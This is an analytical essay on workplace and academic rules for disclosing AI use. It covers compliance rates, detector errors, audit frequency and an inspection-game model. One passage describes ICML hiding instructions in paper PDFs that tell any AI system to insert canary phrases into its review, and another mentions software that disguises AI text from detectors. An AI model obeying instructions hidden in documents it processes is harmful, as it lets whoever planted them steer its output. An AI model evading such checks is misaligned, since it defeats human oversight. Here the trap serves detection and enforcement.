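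Suppose the editor secretly pastes the article into another chatbot, asks if it is accurate, and approves it unread. The newspaper still holds editorial responsibility, which meets one of the exception's two conditions. On the most natural reading, the other is not met, because no human has reviewed the text. The newspaper could argue that the editor exercised editorial control by deciding to publish. But if that were enough, any publisher with an editor could use the exception even when nobody read the text, which would defeat its purpose. No reported court decision appears to have settled the point.

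Using AI for a review doesn't rule out the exception, as long as a person examined the text. An editor who asks a chatbot for a list of possible errors and then reads the article has still reviewed it. A publisher that loses the exception without knowing it could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, although regulators have to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent. A publisher would be safer if its editors recorded what they checked instead of only giving their approval.

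### How many people comply

Scientific journals provide the best evidence on compliance, because they have had disclosure rules since 2023 and publish the results. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. He and Bu found no policy for the rest. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure, bringing the share to about 85%.

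Few authors seem to have complied. He and Bu searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed help from an AI writing tool, or about 0.1%. Other studies have found higher rates:

| Study | Papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 published in many fields, 2023 to 2025 | 0.1% |
| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals, 2023 to 2025 | 2.7% |
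| Cokyasar | Sample of engineering articles published in 2025 | 3.7% |
| *Lexical Diffusion* | 633 published in an ophthalmology journal, 2024 to 2026 | 4.4% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals, 2024 | 5.7% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% |

The 0.1% figure is probably too low. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, although some journals want them elsewhere, and open-access papers were easier to obtain. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) used a random sample that included subscription articles, and four in five of the disclosures it found came from a single publisher. A study that missed one publisher's papers could therefore miss most of the disclosures.

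Asking every author about AI use also seems to increase disclosure. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, asks authors about it when they submit a manuscript. At one of its journals, *JAMA Network Open*, 4.1% declared AI use, according to *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues). *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found acknowledgements of AI writing help in only 15 of 7,251 articles published in the same journal, or 0.2%. These figures differ partly because the second study began before ChatGPT existed and left out uses such as data analysis. Some authors may also have told the editors about their AI use without telling readers.

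EMNLP and ICLR are conferences for AI researchers, who may find AI use less embarrassing to admit. ICLR encouraged authors to put the disclosure in a separate section, which may have reminded them to write one. The high disclosure rates show only that many authors disclosed some use of AI. Among the ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper and 2.1% mentioned generating artificial data. Authors may use AI more often for editing, or they may be more willing to disclose widely accepted uses.

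To measure compliance, researchers must compare disclosure with actual use. Wolfrath and colleagues ran the *JAMA Network Open* articles through a commercial AI detector, which flagged 195 as containing AI-generated text. Six of those, or 3.1%, included a disclosure. The share of articles flagged rose from zero in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025. The detector did not flag the other nine articles that included a disclosure of AI writing help, perhaps because the AI had contributed little. It also flagged a few articles from before chatbots became popular, so some of the 195 articles may not have needed a disclosure.

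He and Bu estimated that in early 2025 there were about 40 papers with signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Their estimate relies on patterns across many papers and cannot distinguish polishing by AI from writing by AI, so some of the 40 may have been within the rules. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, compared their 5.7% disclosure rate with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their research. These comparisons all have weaknesses, but they suggest that most AI use goes undisclosed even where disclosure is required.

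*The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a *Nature* survey in which 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% said they hadn't but would be willing to. Outside science, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) found a steady increase in undisclosed AI text in the British and Swedish parliaments from 2022, though the rules there are vaguer (*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*).

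The effect of these rules is harder to know. AI use grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one, but disclosure rules are meant to make people open about using AI, not to stop them. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with policies, close to the share of journals that had them. This suggests the policies had little effect on openness either, although 76 is a small number and some policies were probably too new to have influenced the papers.

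### Why a disclosure rule can punish the honest

If admitting AI use would lower the manager's trust in the analyst by 20 points and exposure would lower it by 50, the analyst can expect to lose less trust by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above 40%. Announcing a rule does little to change this if nobody checks, and Schilke and Reimann found that compulsory disclosure reduces trust as much as voluntary disclosure does.

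Some disclosure rules put honest people at a disadvantage. Linux maintainers can reject a disclosed AI contribution, review it more strictly or leave it until later. This makes sense because AI lets people submit far more code than anyone can review, but a programmer who doesn't disclose their AI use avoids this treatment. Similarly, a manager who checks only the reports that disclose AI use will find only the honest analysts' mistakes and conclude that those analysts are more careless than the others.

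She may also trust reports with no disclosure too much, because the rule gives her a reason to assume that people wrote them. Suppose AI wrote 40 out of 100 reports and the analysts disclosed four. If she takes the remaining 96 for human work, she is wrong about 36 of them.

A manager can reduce these drawbacks by checking some reports whether or not they carry a disclosure, so that staying silent no longer leads to an easier review. She can also promise not to punish anyone merely for disclosing permitted AI use. The promise needs limits, because a firm still has to act if an analyst admits giving a client's secrets to a private chatbot. If the firm bans AI, it could treat employees who promptly admit using it more leniently than those it catches. Ye recommends letting people disclose AI help without immediate punishment and having procedures for correcting the work if it turns out to be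 wrong.

### The case against general disclosure

Critics of general disclosure rules argue that disclosure becomes a formality. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical statement in 95 ICLR submissions that did not share authors. The statement gave details of the editing and promised to take full responsibility, but it is very unlikely to have described all 95 papers accurately. A detector also flagged the statement as AI-generated.

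A disclosure also gives readers little information about quality, since "AI-assisted" can describe both a checked report and an unchecked one. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, objects that yes-or-no statements hide the difference between help with language and help that affects how a paper interprets its data. Fourteen of the Microsoft employees surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues complained about another kind of disclosure, a note asking the reader to verify AI-generated content. One felt that colleagues who sent such notes were subcontracting the work to the recipient.

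Disclosure can also invite prejudice, and some workers risk more than others. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that researchers who disclose help with translation may reveal that English is not their first language. Authors may also worry about being judged for not using AI. Matsubara suggests that a journal could ask why someone who submitted important results in awkward English had not used it.

Better rules can meet some of these objections. A specific statement such as "I could not find the source for claim 12" is harder to copy than a standard sentence. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template in which authors explain how they reviewed the AI's work, for example by having two people test the code. It also includes a declaration of responsibility, which 71% of the researchers surveyed expected but only 23% of ICLR disclosures and 2% of EMNLP disclosures contained. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use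 Disclosure* found that most of the journal editors interviewed also wanted authors to declare responsibility and name the tool and the task, but authors often didn't. Journals can also hide disclosures about language help from reviewers until the reviewers have judged the paper.

Disclosure can also protect workers, who can point to what they disclosed from the start if a detector later exaggerates their AI use. At the editors' panel in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a participant named Glickman argued for disclosure on scientific grounds, because researchers who try several models and keep the output they like best can distort their results, and nobody can account for that unless the researchers mention it.

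A rule that only requires the words "AI-assisted" on every document puts honest workers at some disadvantage and gives readers almost nothing to act on. A rule that requires workers to state what they checked gives readers much more, and it can apply to everyone, including those who used no AI.

### A model hand-over statement

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest attaching a short summary to AI-supported work. It would cover who is accountable, what the AI contributed, what people checked, which questions are still open and what the recipient needs to do. For the 40-claim report, it might read:

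> I used the firm's licensed chatbot to find sources and draft all 40 claims. I gave it no client files. I wrote the conclusions myself.
>
> From 3 to 5 March I opened the cited sources and compared each one with its claim. I could not find the publications cited for claims 12 and 29, so I removed both claims. The other 38 match their sources. Priya Shah repeated the check for the six figures that matter most to the client's decision. Neither of us looked for newer figures for claims 7 and 8. Please decide whether the client needs them before you send the report.
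>
> I can explain every claim, and I vouch for the report. If anyone finds an error, I will correct it.
>
> Daniel Reed, 5 March

The opening paragraph lets the manager deal with anything that depends on whether AI was used, such as a promise to the client that people would do the research. The middle is more important because it lists which checks took place, who did them and what they left out, so she can decide whether to send the report or ask for more work. The end names one person she can call, though this doesn't relieve her or the firm of responsibility.

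If the analyst had opened none of the sources, an honest statement would have to include that, and the manager would then know not to send the report yet. She also has to give analysts time for the checks so that they can answer honestly. Asking analysts who work without AI for the same statement avoids singling anyone out and may also catch a few misread tables.

The analyst could still lie, but he would have to invent specific checks, and the manager could test his account by opening a few of the sources. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that an AI could draft the summary from the history of the work, and the sender could then confirm and complete it. The analyst should write the paragraph about the checks himself, because a chatbot can easily produce a convincing account of checks that nobody made.

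## How to audit for hidden AI use, and how often

An analyst who signs a hand-over statement may be lying about the sources he opened. The manager can find out through an output audit, which tests whether the work is correct however he produced it, or an origin audit, which looks into whether and how he used AI.

If a chatbot wrote a report of 40 true claims at a firm that bans chatbots, the report passes an output audit but fails an origin audit. If the analyst wrote it himself and misread two tables, it fails the output audit but passes the origin audit. A manager who mainly wants true claims should spend most of her auditing time on output audits and keep origin audits for work where AI use matters in itself.

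An origin audit also has to fit the rule it enforces. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, compare two people reviewing a scientific paper. One writes a full assessment and has a model correct the English, which most conferences allow. The other pastes the confidential paper into a public chatbot, which breaks the rules, and then writes the whole review unaided. A program that checks only the wording will rate the first review as more suspicious. Similarly, the text of the 40-claim report would not show whether the analyst had uploaded a client's file.

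| Instrument | Kind of audit | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the cited sources | Output | Whether a source exists and supports the claim | Better sources that the analyst left out |
| Asking the analyst to explain the work | Both | Whether he understands it and can defend it | AI use by someone who studied the result afterwards |
| Version history | Origin | When each passage appeared and how it changed | Chatbot text that he typed in by hand |
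| Company tool logs | Origin | What he asked an approved tool and what it answered | Private accounts and phones |
| AI-text detector | Origin | Whether the wording resembles AI text | Uploaded files, and a chatbot's ideas in his own words |
| Hidden instructions in a document | Origin | That someone gave the document to a chatbot and copied out the answer | Anyone who rewrote the answer |

### How many sources to open

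Suppose two of the 40 claims are false and the manager opens 10 sources at random. She misses both false claims only if their sources are among the 30 she doesn't open. The chance of that is 30/40 × 29/39, or about 56%, so she has about a 44% chance of finding at least one. If she opens 20, the chance rises to about 76%. She has to open 31 to reach 95%, so if she wants that much certainty, she might as well open all 40.

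A small sample can therefore easily miss a few errors in a report, but it is better at exposing an analyst who makes many. If ten of the 40 claims were false, a manager who opened just five sources would have a 78% chance of finding at least one of them. Repeating small checks also improves the odds. If the analyst submits ten reports with two false claims in each, and the manager opens five sources every time, she has a 93% chance of catching at least one false claim across the ten reports, although some of the clients will already have received bad figures.

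She should always open the sources for the claims that matter most to the client, plus a few chosen at random so that the analyst can't predict which ones she will check. If she finds an invented publication, she should open all the rest, which the lawyers in *Lacey* failed to do.

Some work is harder to check by sampling. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a mathematical proof in a formal language can be delegated to someone untrusted because it is easy to check, while open-ended research needs either a trusted person or oversight that takes a lot of work. The 40-claim report falls between these. Anyone can check whether a source supports a claim, but only someone who knows the subject can tell whether the analyst chose good sources. Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish between continuous monitoring, periodic checks, and checks triggered by an event. A manager with 20 analysts cannot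 watch them all continuously, but she can check a few reports at random and look harder at one that arrives surprisingly fast.

An output audit sometimes also turns up evidence of how the work was produced. The AI conference ICLR lists invented references as a common result of extensive or careless AI use, and it rejects papers whose authors used AI extensively without disclosing it. But people were copying wrong references from one another long before chatbots existed, so the manager should ask the analyst what happened before accusing him.

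### Asking for an explanation and reading the drafts

Asking the analyst about the report takes perhaps 15 minutes and needs no software. The best questions concern choices that the finished text doesn't explain, such as why he preferred one estimate to another or which sources he rejected. An analyst who pasted in a chatbot's answer will struggle with these. The questions won't expose someone who used a chatbot and then studied the material, but that matters little if the manager only wants an analyst who can explain and defend the work.

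The method can also mislead her. A nervous or junior analyst may give a poor account of research he did himself, and anyone may forget the details of a report after six months. No study appears to have measured how often workplace interviews of this kind reach the wrong conclusion, so a bad answer is reason to check more sources but not enough to justify dismissing someone.

The manager can compare the analyst's account with the document's version history. Many word processors save earlier versions, so she may be able to see whether 3,000 words were typed over two days or pasted in all at once. Neither pattern proves much by itself, because people often draft in one program and finish in another, and an analyst can copy a chatbot's answer by hand.

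NeurIPS, a large AI conference, used version histories in 2026 to settle doubtful cases. Its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The organisers ran all 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and rejected 178 outright (NeurIPS, 2026). For another 123, they gave authors a chance to prove that they had complied. These authors had to supply a version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its edits.

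This test is sensible because it concerns what the AI contributed, which a detector can't measure. It was hard on authors who had followed the rules but kept no drafts, since the policy required them only to declare how they used AI. An employer who wants to rely on version histories should tell staff before the work begins to keep them.

### Company logs

If the firm provides its own chatbot, it can usually keep a record of what each employee asked and what the chatbot answered. A passage that appears in both the log and the report is close to proof of where it came from. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend sending AI use through an approved tool because an auditor with a reliable log can look up what happened instead of guessing from the style of the text. If everyone has an approved chatbot, AI-like text that doesn't appear in its log also suggests that someone used a different one.

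A log of chatbot use won't show whether the analyst opened the 40 sources afterwards, and an empty log may mean only that he used his phone. AI-written records are even less reliable. In one interview that Van Nuenen and colleagues analysed, a project lead said that AI note-takers left tasks unassigned when someone had accepted them, and turned passing remarks into tasks. A firm that relied on such minutes to find out who had agreed to check a report might blame the wrong person.

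### The fines over private messages

American financial regulators have already penalized firms whose staff moved their work to tools the firms couldn't see. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep copies of their business communications for at least three years. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage admitted that it had not kept messages its staff sent about business over WhatsApp, text and personal email. It agreed to pay the SEC $125 million, and JPMorgan businesses paid another $75 million to the regulator of derivatives markets. The following September, 16 financial firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion, and the derivatives regulator announced penalties of $710 million. By late 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms.

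JPMorgan banned staff from using these channels, but senior managers who were supposed to enforce the ban used them too. The SEC didn't have to prove that any message had misled a client, because failing to keep the records was itself the offence. An employer with a duty to keep records can therefore breach that duty when an employee secretly uses a tool, even if the employer had forbidden it.

If a broker has a private chatbot draft an email and then sends it to a client, the firm must keep the email like any other. It is less clear whether the rule covers the broker's questions to the chatbot or unsent drafts, and no regulator appears to have published a fine for hidden chatbot use. The analyst's firm is not a broker and has no such duty by law, but a client could require it by contract to record who opened each source. That record would be more useful than a transcript and would also cover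 claims people researched without AI.

The SEC also rewarded self-reporting. In September 2024 eleven firms agreed to pay more than $88 million combined, but the SEC imposed no penalty on Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had reported its own failures, cooperated and improved its procedures.

### Privacy and the move to phones

An origin audit can reveal far more about a person than whether they used AI, because a complete log may contain half-formed ideas, health questions and complaints about the boss. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia warn that a conference that recorded its reviewers' keystrokes would only replace one failure of governance with another.

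In Europe, the law limits how employers can monitor staff's chatbot use. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had recorded an engineer's messages on a work account and dismissed him for using the account for personal messages. The European Court of Human Rights held that the Romanian courts had not properly protected his private life, and that they should have considered whether he had received notice, how far the monitoring went, what justified it, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. An employer who wants to use chatbot logs as evidence should therefore tell staff in advance what it records and who can read it.

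Detection software also raises privacy problems. Sending a client's report to an outside detector may break the same promise of confidentiality that the analyst would break by pasting it into a chatbot. NeurIPS had an agreement that Pangram would keep none of the papers. General-purpose AI models can sometimes identify who wrote an anonymous text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writers of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. Writers were easier to identify when more of their work was probably in the model's training data, so most office workers are harder to identify than well-published scientists. Still, an employer who put an anonymous staff survey through such a model to look for AI text could learn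 who had complained.

Closer monitoring of office computers gives staff a reason to use their own phones, which the employer usually has much less right to inspect. The company's logs will then show less AI use even if actual use hasn't changed, and a manager could easily mistake that for compliance. Opening the cited sources and asking the analyst to explain the work are equally effective whichever device the analyst used.

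### What AI-text detectors get wrong

Most commercial detectors are programs that have learned from large numbers of human and AI texts. Pangram splits a document into windows of roughly 250 to 350 words and estimates for each one how likely it is to contain AI text. Recent studies have found that detectors are very good at telling wholly human writing from wholly AI writing, and much worse at anything in between:

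| Study | AI text tested | Detector | Share caught | False alarms on human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Fully AI documents from 24 datasets | Pangram 4.1 | 97% | None of 9,687 |
| Desai and colleagues | The same | Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model | 97% | 1 of 9,687 |
| Saha and colleagues | Fully AI peer reviews | Pangram | 98.3% | None |
| Saha and colleagues | The same | GPTZero | 95.8% | 1% |
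| Nakajima and Mizuno | Human abstracts that 23 models rewrote | Pangram 3.3.2 | 20% to 94%, depending on the model | 1 of 5,000 |
| Karr and colleagues | Human abstracts that one model refined | Pangram 3.2 | 64% to 80% | None of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 |
| Karr and colleagues | The same | GPTZero | 38% to 49% | None of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 |

One of Desai's co-authors on the study with the most favourable result works at Pangram. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) used human reviews that may have been in the detectors' training data, which would inflate its figures. But several groups found that false alarms on purely human text are now rare, so the old objection that detectors constantly accuse people who wrote everything themselves is now much weaker for English text.

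The main difficulty is text that a person wrote and a model polished. Saha and colleagues had models improve the grammar and flow of human reviews, which many conferences allow, and Pangram and GPTZero labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the results as fully AI. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, report far higher rates for abstracts that a model had refined. Their instructions invited heavier rewriting, and they counted any score of at least one half as AI, whereas Saha and colleagues left out texts labelled "mixed". Whether flagging polished text is a success or a false alarm depends on the employer's rule about AI editing.

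Employers can increase false alarms by reading a detector's labels too broadly. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. False alarms were rare when the researchers counted only the label "AI". When they also counted "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false alarm rate rose about tenfold.

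Detectors also go out of date. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The detector Pangram missed only 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Meta's newer Muse-Glimmer. Detectors that the researchers trained themselves also failed suddenly. One trained on Meta's earlier models caught just 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model, caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts.

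Pangram has since retired the version they tested. Its successor did well in the study by Desai and colleagues, but the table's 97% is for text that AI wrote from scratch, so it doesn't show that Pangram has solved the problem with rewrites. An employer should ask when someone last tested a detector and on which models.

Detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. The two programs disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled as AI and GPTZero labelled as human. Whether a journalist is suspected of using AI could therefore depend on which program the editor bought.

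An analyst can also put a chatbot's ideas in his own words. The manager will then learn nothing about the analysis from a detector that correctly identifies the wording as human. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge who had supplied the ideas separately from who had written the text. When people had written up an AI's ideas, the leading commercial models recognised the ideas as AI's between 30% and 98% of the time. These texts were stories, so the results may not carry over to business reports. Van Nuenen and colleagues argue that no software can detect missing effort. Workers in the interviews deleted dashes and other signs of AI style, but had no need to disguise the research they had skipped.

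Software that disguises AI text makes detectors even less effective against deliberate deception. Karr and colleagues found that one such product got nearly all the AI text past both detectors. Someone who openly uses a chatbot to tidy their English may therefore be more likely to be accused than someone who hides that AI wrote their whole report. Karr and colleagues advise using detector scores only alongside drafts, revision histories, disclosures and the author's explanation.

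### How often a flag is right

Even a good detector can be wrong about many of the people it flags if few people are breaking the rule. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 reports through a detector that catches 90% of those with hidden AI use and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 300 reports contain hidden AI use, the detector flags 270 of them and 7 of the other 700, so about 97% of its flags are correct. If only 30 do, it flags 27 of them and about 10 of the other 970, so about 74% of its flags are correct. A manager who disciplined every flagged analyst would then punish an innocent one about one time in four.

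Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia give a starker example, in which a detector screens 20,000 papers and catches 80% of violations, again with a 1% false alarm rate. If 1% of the papers broke the rule, the detector would flag 160 of them, along with 198 papers that complied.

If the false-alarm rate is really as low as one in 5,000, a flag at the firm with 30 hidden cases would be right more than 99% of the time. But flags would be less reliable if the firm allowed AI to polish reports. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 reports are wholly AI-written against the rules, 400 have had permitted polishing, and the other 570 were written without AI. Pangram would flag about 29 of the 30 and 12 of the 400 at the rates Saha and colleagues measured, so around 30% of the flags would fall on analysts who had done nothing wrong.

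The manager can do better by treating a flag as a reason to ask questions. Suppose that, in the firm where 27 flags are right and about 10 are wrong, 80% of the guilty analysts but only 5% of the innocent ones fail to explain their reports. About 98% of those who failed both tests would then be guilty, but she would catch about 22 of the 30 guilty analysts instead of 27. These percentages are invented, and the improvement would be smaller if the same people tended to fail both tests for innocent reasons, such as writing and speaking in a second language.

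### The hidden instructions at ICML

In 2026, ICML used hidden instructions to enforce a ban on AI use by some of its reviewers. This origin audit made almost no false accusations but missed most of the hidden AI use. The other reviewers could use AI for limited purposes, and no reviewer who had insisted on being able to use AI was under the ban. ICML's *LLM Policy* warned that the organisers could reject the papers of reviewers who broke their assigned rule.

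*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked reviews for AI use that broke the rules. They made a list of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any AI system to include both in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the paper and copied out the answer would submit a review containing both phrases. Any particular pair had less than one chance in ten billion of being picked, and the organisers estimated the risk of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

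The conference found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had broken the ban. It deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers by 398 of those reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues made no claim about how good the reviews were or what the reviewers had intended. They admitted that the method was easy to get around and that people knew about it for almost the whole review period.

An anonymous survey suggests that far more reviewers broke the ban than were caught. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.5% of some 53,000 reviews under the ban were flagged. In the later survey, which excluded reviewers already caught, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) said they had used AI. If that share held for all of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban, about 2,500 used AI, five times as many as the hidden instructions exposed. This is only a rough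 estimate, because people who volunteer for a survey may not be typical.

Pangram classified about 52% of a sample of reviews for papers under the ban as human-written. Not all of the rest were violations, since the rule excused accidental AI use in search engines and grammar checkers, and the detector can be wrong. But such cases can't easily explain the wide gap between 1.5% and these figures. The hidden instructions could catch only people who gave the paper to a chatbot and used its answer nearly unchanged. Surveyed reviewers who used AI mostly had it polish their own text or help them understand the paper.

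The ban had some effect. The organisers randomly assigned some of the reviewers who would accept either rule to one of the two, and Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban, compared with 35% where limited AI use was allowed. The choice of rule made almost no difference to the scores that papers received, but many reviewers broke their rule under both policies, so this doesn't show that AI use is harmless. Of those allowed limited AI use, 36.5% admitted a use that the conference had explicitly forbidden, such as having AI identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers often blamed their workload or said they were unsure where the limit was.

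NeurIPS used hidden instructions too, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer said a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. He had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replied that researchers had given it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews pasted from AI.

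A manager could hide instructions in a brief in the same way, but unlike a conference, which deals with thousands of near-strangers, she has to go on working with the analyst after he finds out. He might also pass the hidden phrases on to a client in the report. Asking him how he knows that claim 17 is true would risk less and tell her more.

### How often to audit

The manager doesn't have to audit every report to make honesty the better choice. Suppose the analyst has used a permitted chatbot and is deciding whether to say so. If he does, he suffers the disclosure penalty, D. If he keeps quiet, he loses nothing unless the manager audits the report and finds out. She audits a share q of all reports, an audit detects hidden AI use with probability d, and the sanction for hiding it is F. His expected loss from keeping quiet is q × d × F, so disclosure pays when

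> q × d × F > D, which means q > D / (d × F).

Suppose a subordinate loses 20 points of trust if he admits using AI and 200 if he is caught hiding it, and an audit detects hidden use 80% of the time. The manager then has to audit more than 20 / (0.8 × 200), or 12.5%, of reports for hiding AI use to lose him more trust on average than admitting it. If she can halve the loss for admitting it to 10 points, the threshold falls to 6.25%.

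The calculation assumes that the manager picks reports at random, and that the analyst knows how often she audits and weighs a loss by its probability. These assumptions may not hold. An analyst who has kept quiet 50 times without trouble will probably think the risk is close to zero, so the manager should tell staff how many reports she has audited and what she found. D also has to include everything the analyst gives up by disclosing his AI use, such as the free afternoon he would lose if she gave him more work.

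By this formula, audits sometimes cannot deter concealment. If he lost only 50 points when discovered, she would have to audit more than half of all reports. If he lost 25 or less, even auditing every report would not make honesty the better choice for him. She could raise the sanction instead, but a severe punishment for not disclosing harmless, permitted AI use would be hard to defend, and it would do more damage when an audit was wrong. If audits wrongly condemn 1% of innocent analysts, auditing 12.5% of 1,000 reports produces about one such case.

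Output audits give the analyst little reason to disclose AI use. Suppose 5% of his AI-assisted reports contain two false claims, and the manager opens 10 sources in each report she audits. If she has a 44% chance of finding a false claim in a report that contains two, her chance of finding one in any AI-assisted report she audits is about 2% (5% × 44%). With the same sanction and disclosure penalty as before, even auditing every report would not lead him to disclose. The audits give him a reason to open the sources himself, because he can then remove the errors she might find. Often she wanted this checking most, but if she also needs to know about the AI use, she has to ask about it or look for it.

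### When the manager can change her mind

So far the manager has kept to a fixed audit rate, but in practice she may stop auditing if she never finds anything. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, which they developed in the 1960s for checking compliance with arms control agreements. Nobody cheats if the inspector always inspects, which makes the inspections seem wasteful, but everybody cheats if she never does. In the simplest version's equilibrium, the inspector inspects some of the time and some people cheat, at rates that leave each side indifferent between its two options.

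Suppose an audit costs the manager £30 of her time, and catching a report with hidden AI use saves the firm £1,000 on average. If an audit has an 80% chance of detecting hidden use, it is worth its cost only when at least 3.75% of reports hide AI use (£30 / (0.8 × £1,000)). When fewer do, she is tempted to stop auditing, and the analysts then have less to fear. In this model, doubling the sanction would not reduce hidden use below 3.75%, because that level depends on the manager's costs and benefits and not on the analysts'. It would only let her audit half as often.

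She can avoid this by announcing that she will audit one report in seven, drawn by lot, and doing so even after months without a problem. That keeps the audit rate above the 12.5% needed to make disclosure the better choice for analysts. An audit that finds nothing still helps deter hidden use, although it may look like wasted time in her budget. Quicker audits would also help, which is another reason to ask analysts to hand in their source notes with the report.

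Under Holmström's principle, a contract should use every signal that adds information about the agent's effort. Weaker instruments, such as an analyst's explanation, a version history or a detector score, are therefore worth having even if they are sometimes wrong. But the basic model treats signals as free and ignores privacy, so the principle doesn't mean that every signal is worth collecting. It also doesn't mean that a weak signal should decide whether someone keeps their job. A detector score is best used to choose which reports to audit, as long as some others are still chosen at random.

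### Four policies compared

The same figures can be used to compare a ban on AI with three alternatives. They assume a sanction of 200 and an 80% chance that an audit detects hidden use:

| Policy | Cost of admitting AI use | Audit rate at which honesty pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 200, if a confession brings the full sanction | 125%, which is impossible | Nobody who has broken the ban has a reason to say so |
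| Disclosure rule without audits | 20 | None, because silence carries no risk | The manager learns only about the people who volunteer |
| Audits without a disclosure rule | 20 | 12.5%, if staff know that silence counts against them | Staff may not know what they were supposed to mention |
| Disclosure with audits and no penalty for honesty | 5 | 3.1% | Colleagues may still think less of those who disclose |

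A ban may still reduce how much AI people use, as it did at ICML, and an employer may need one to protect secrets. The employer can make people more willing to confess by treating those who come forward early more leniently, as the SEC did with Qatalyst. Audits without a disclosure rule are reasonable if the manager cares only about errors, because she can then audit only the output and ignore how the analyst worked.

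The cost in the table is 5 under the last policy because the manager can't control what colleagues think. Her promise not to punish honest disclosure also has to cover the informal penalties she does control. If analysts who disclose AI use get duller assignments or twice as many reports, they will soon stop disclosing it.

NeurIPS came close to combining disclosure with audits. It normally rejected a paper if the detector Pangram flagged at least 90% of its text windows, but lowered the limit to 50% if the authors declared no AI use or made no declaration. The lower limit accounted for 22 of the 178 rejections. Disclosing AI use therefore gave authors some protection, but not if Pangram flagged nearly the whole paper.

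No experiment appears to have tested all four policies on comparable workers, so the ranking is based on the model and these partial examples. An employer could test it cheaply by giving similar teams different rules for three months, checking the same number of sources from each team's reports, and counting disclosures and false claims.
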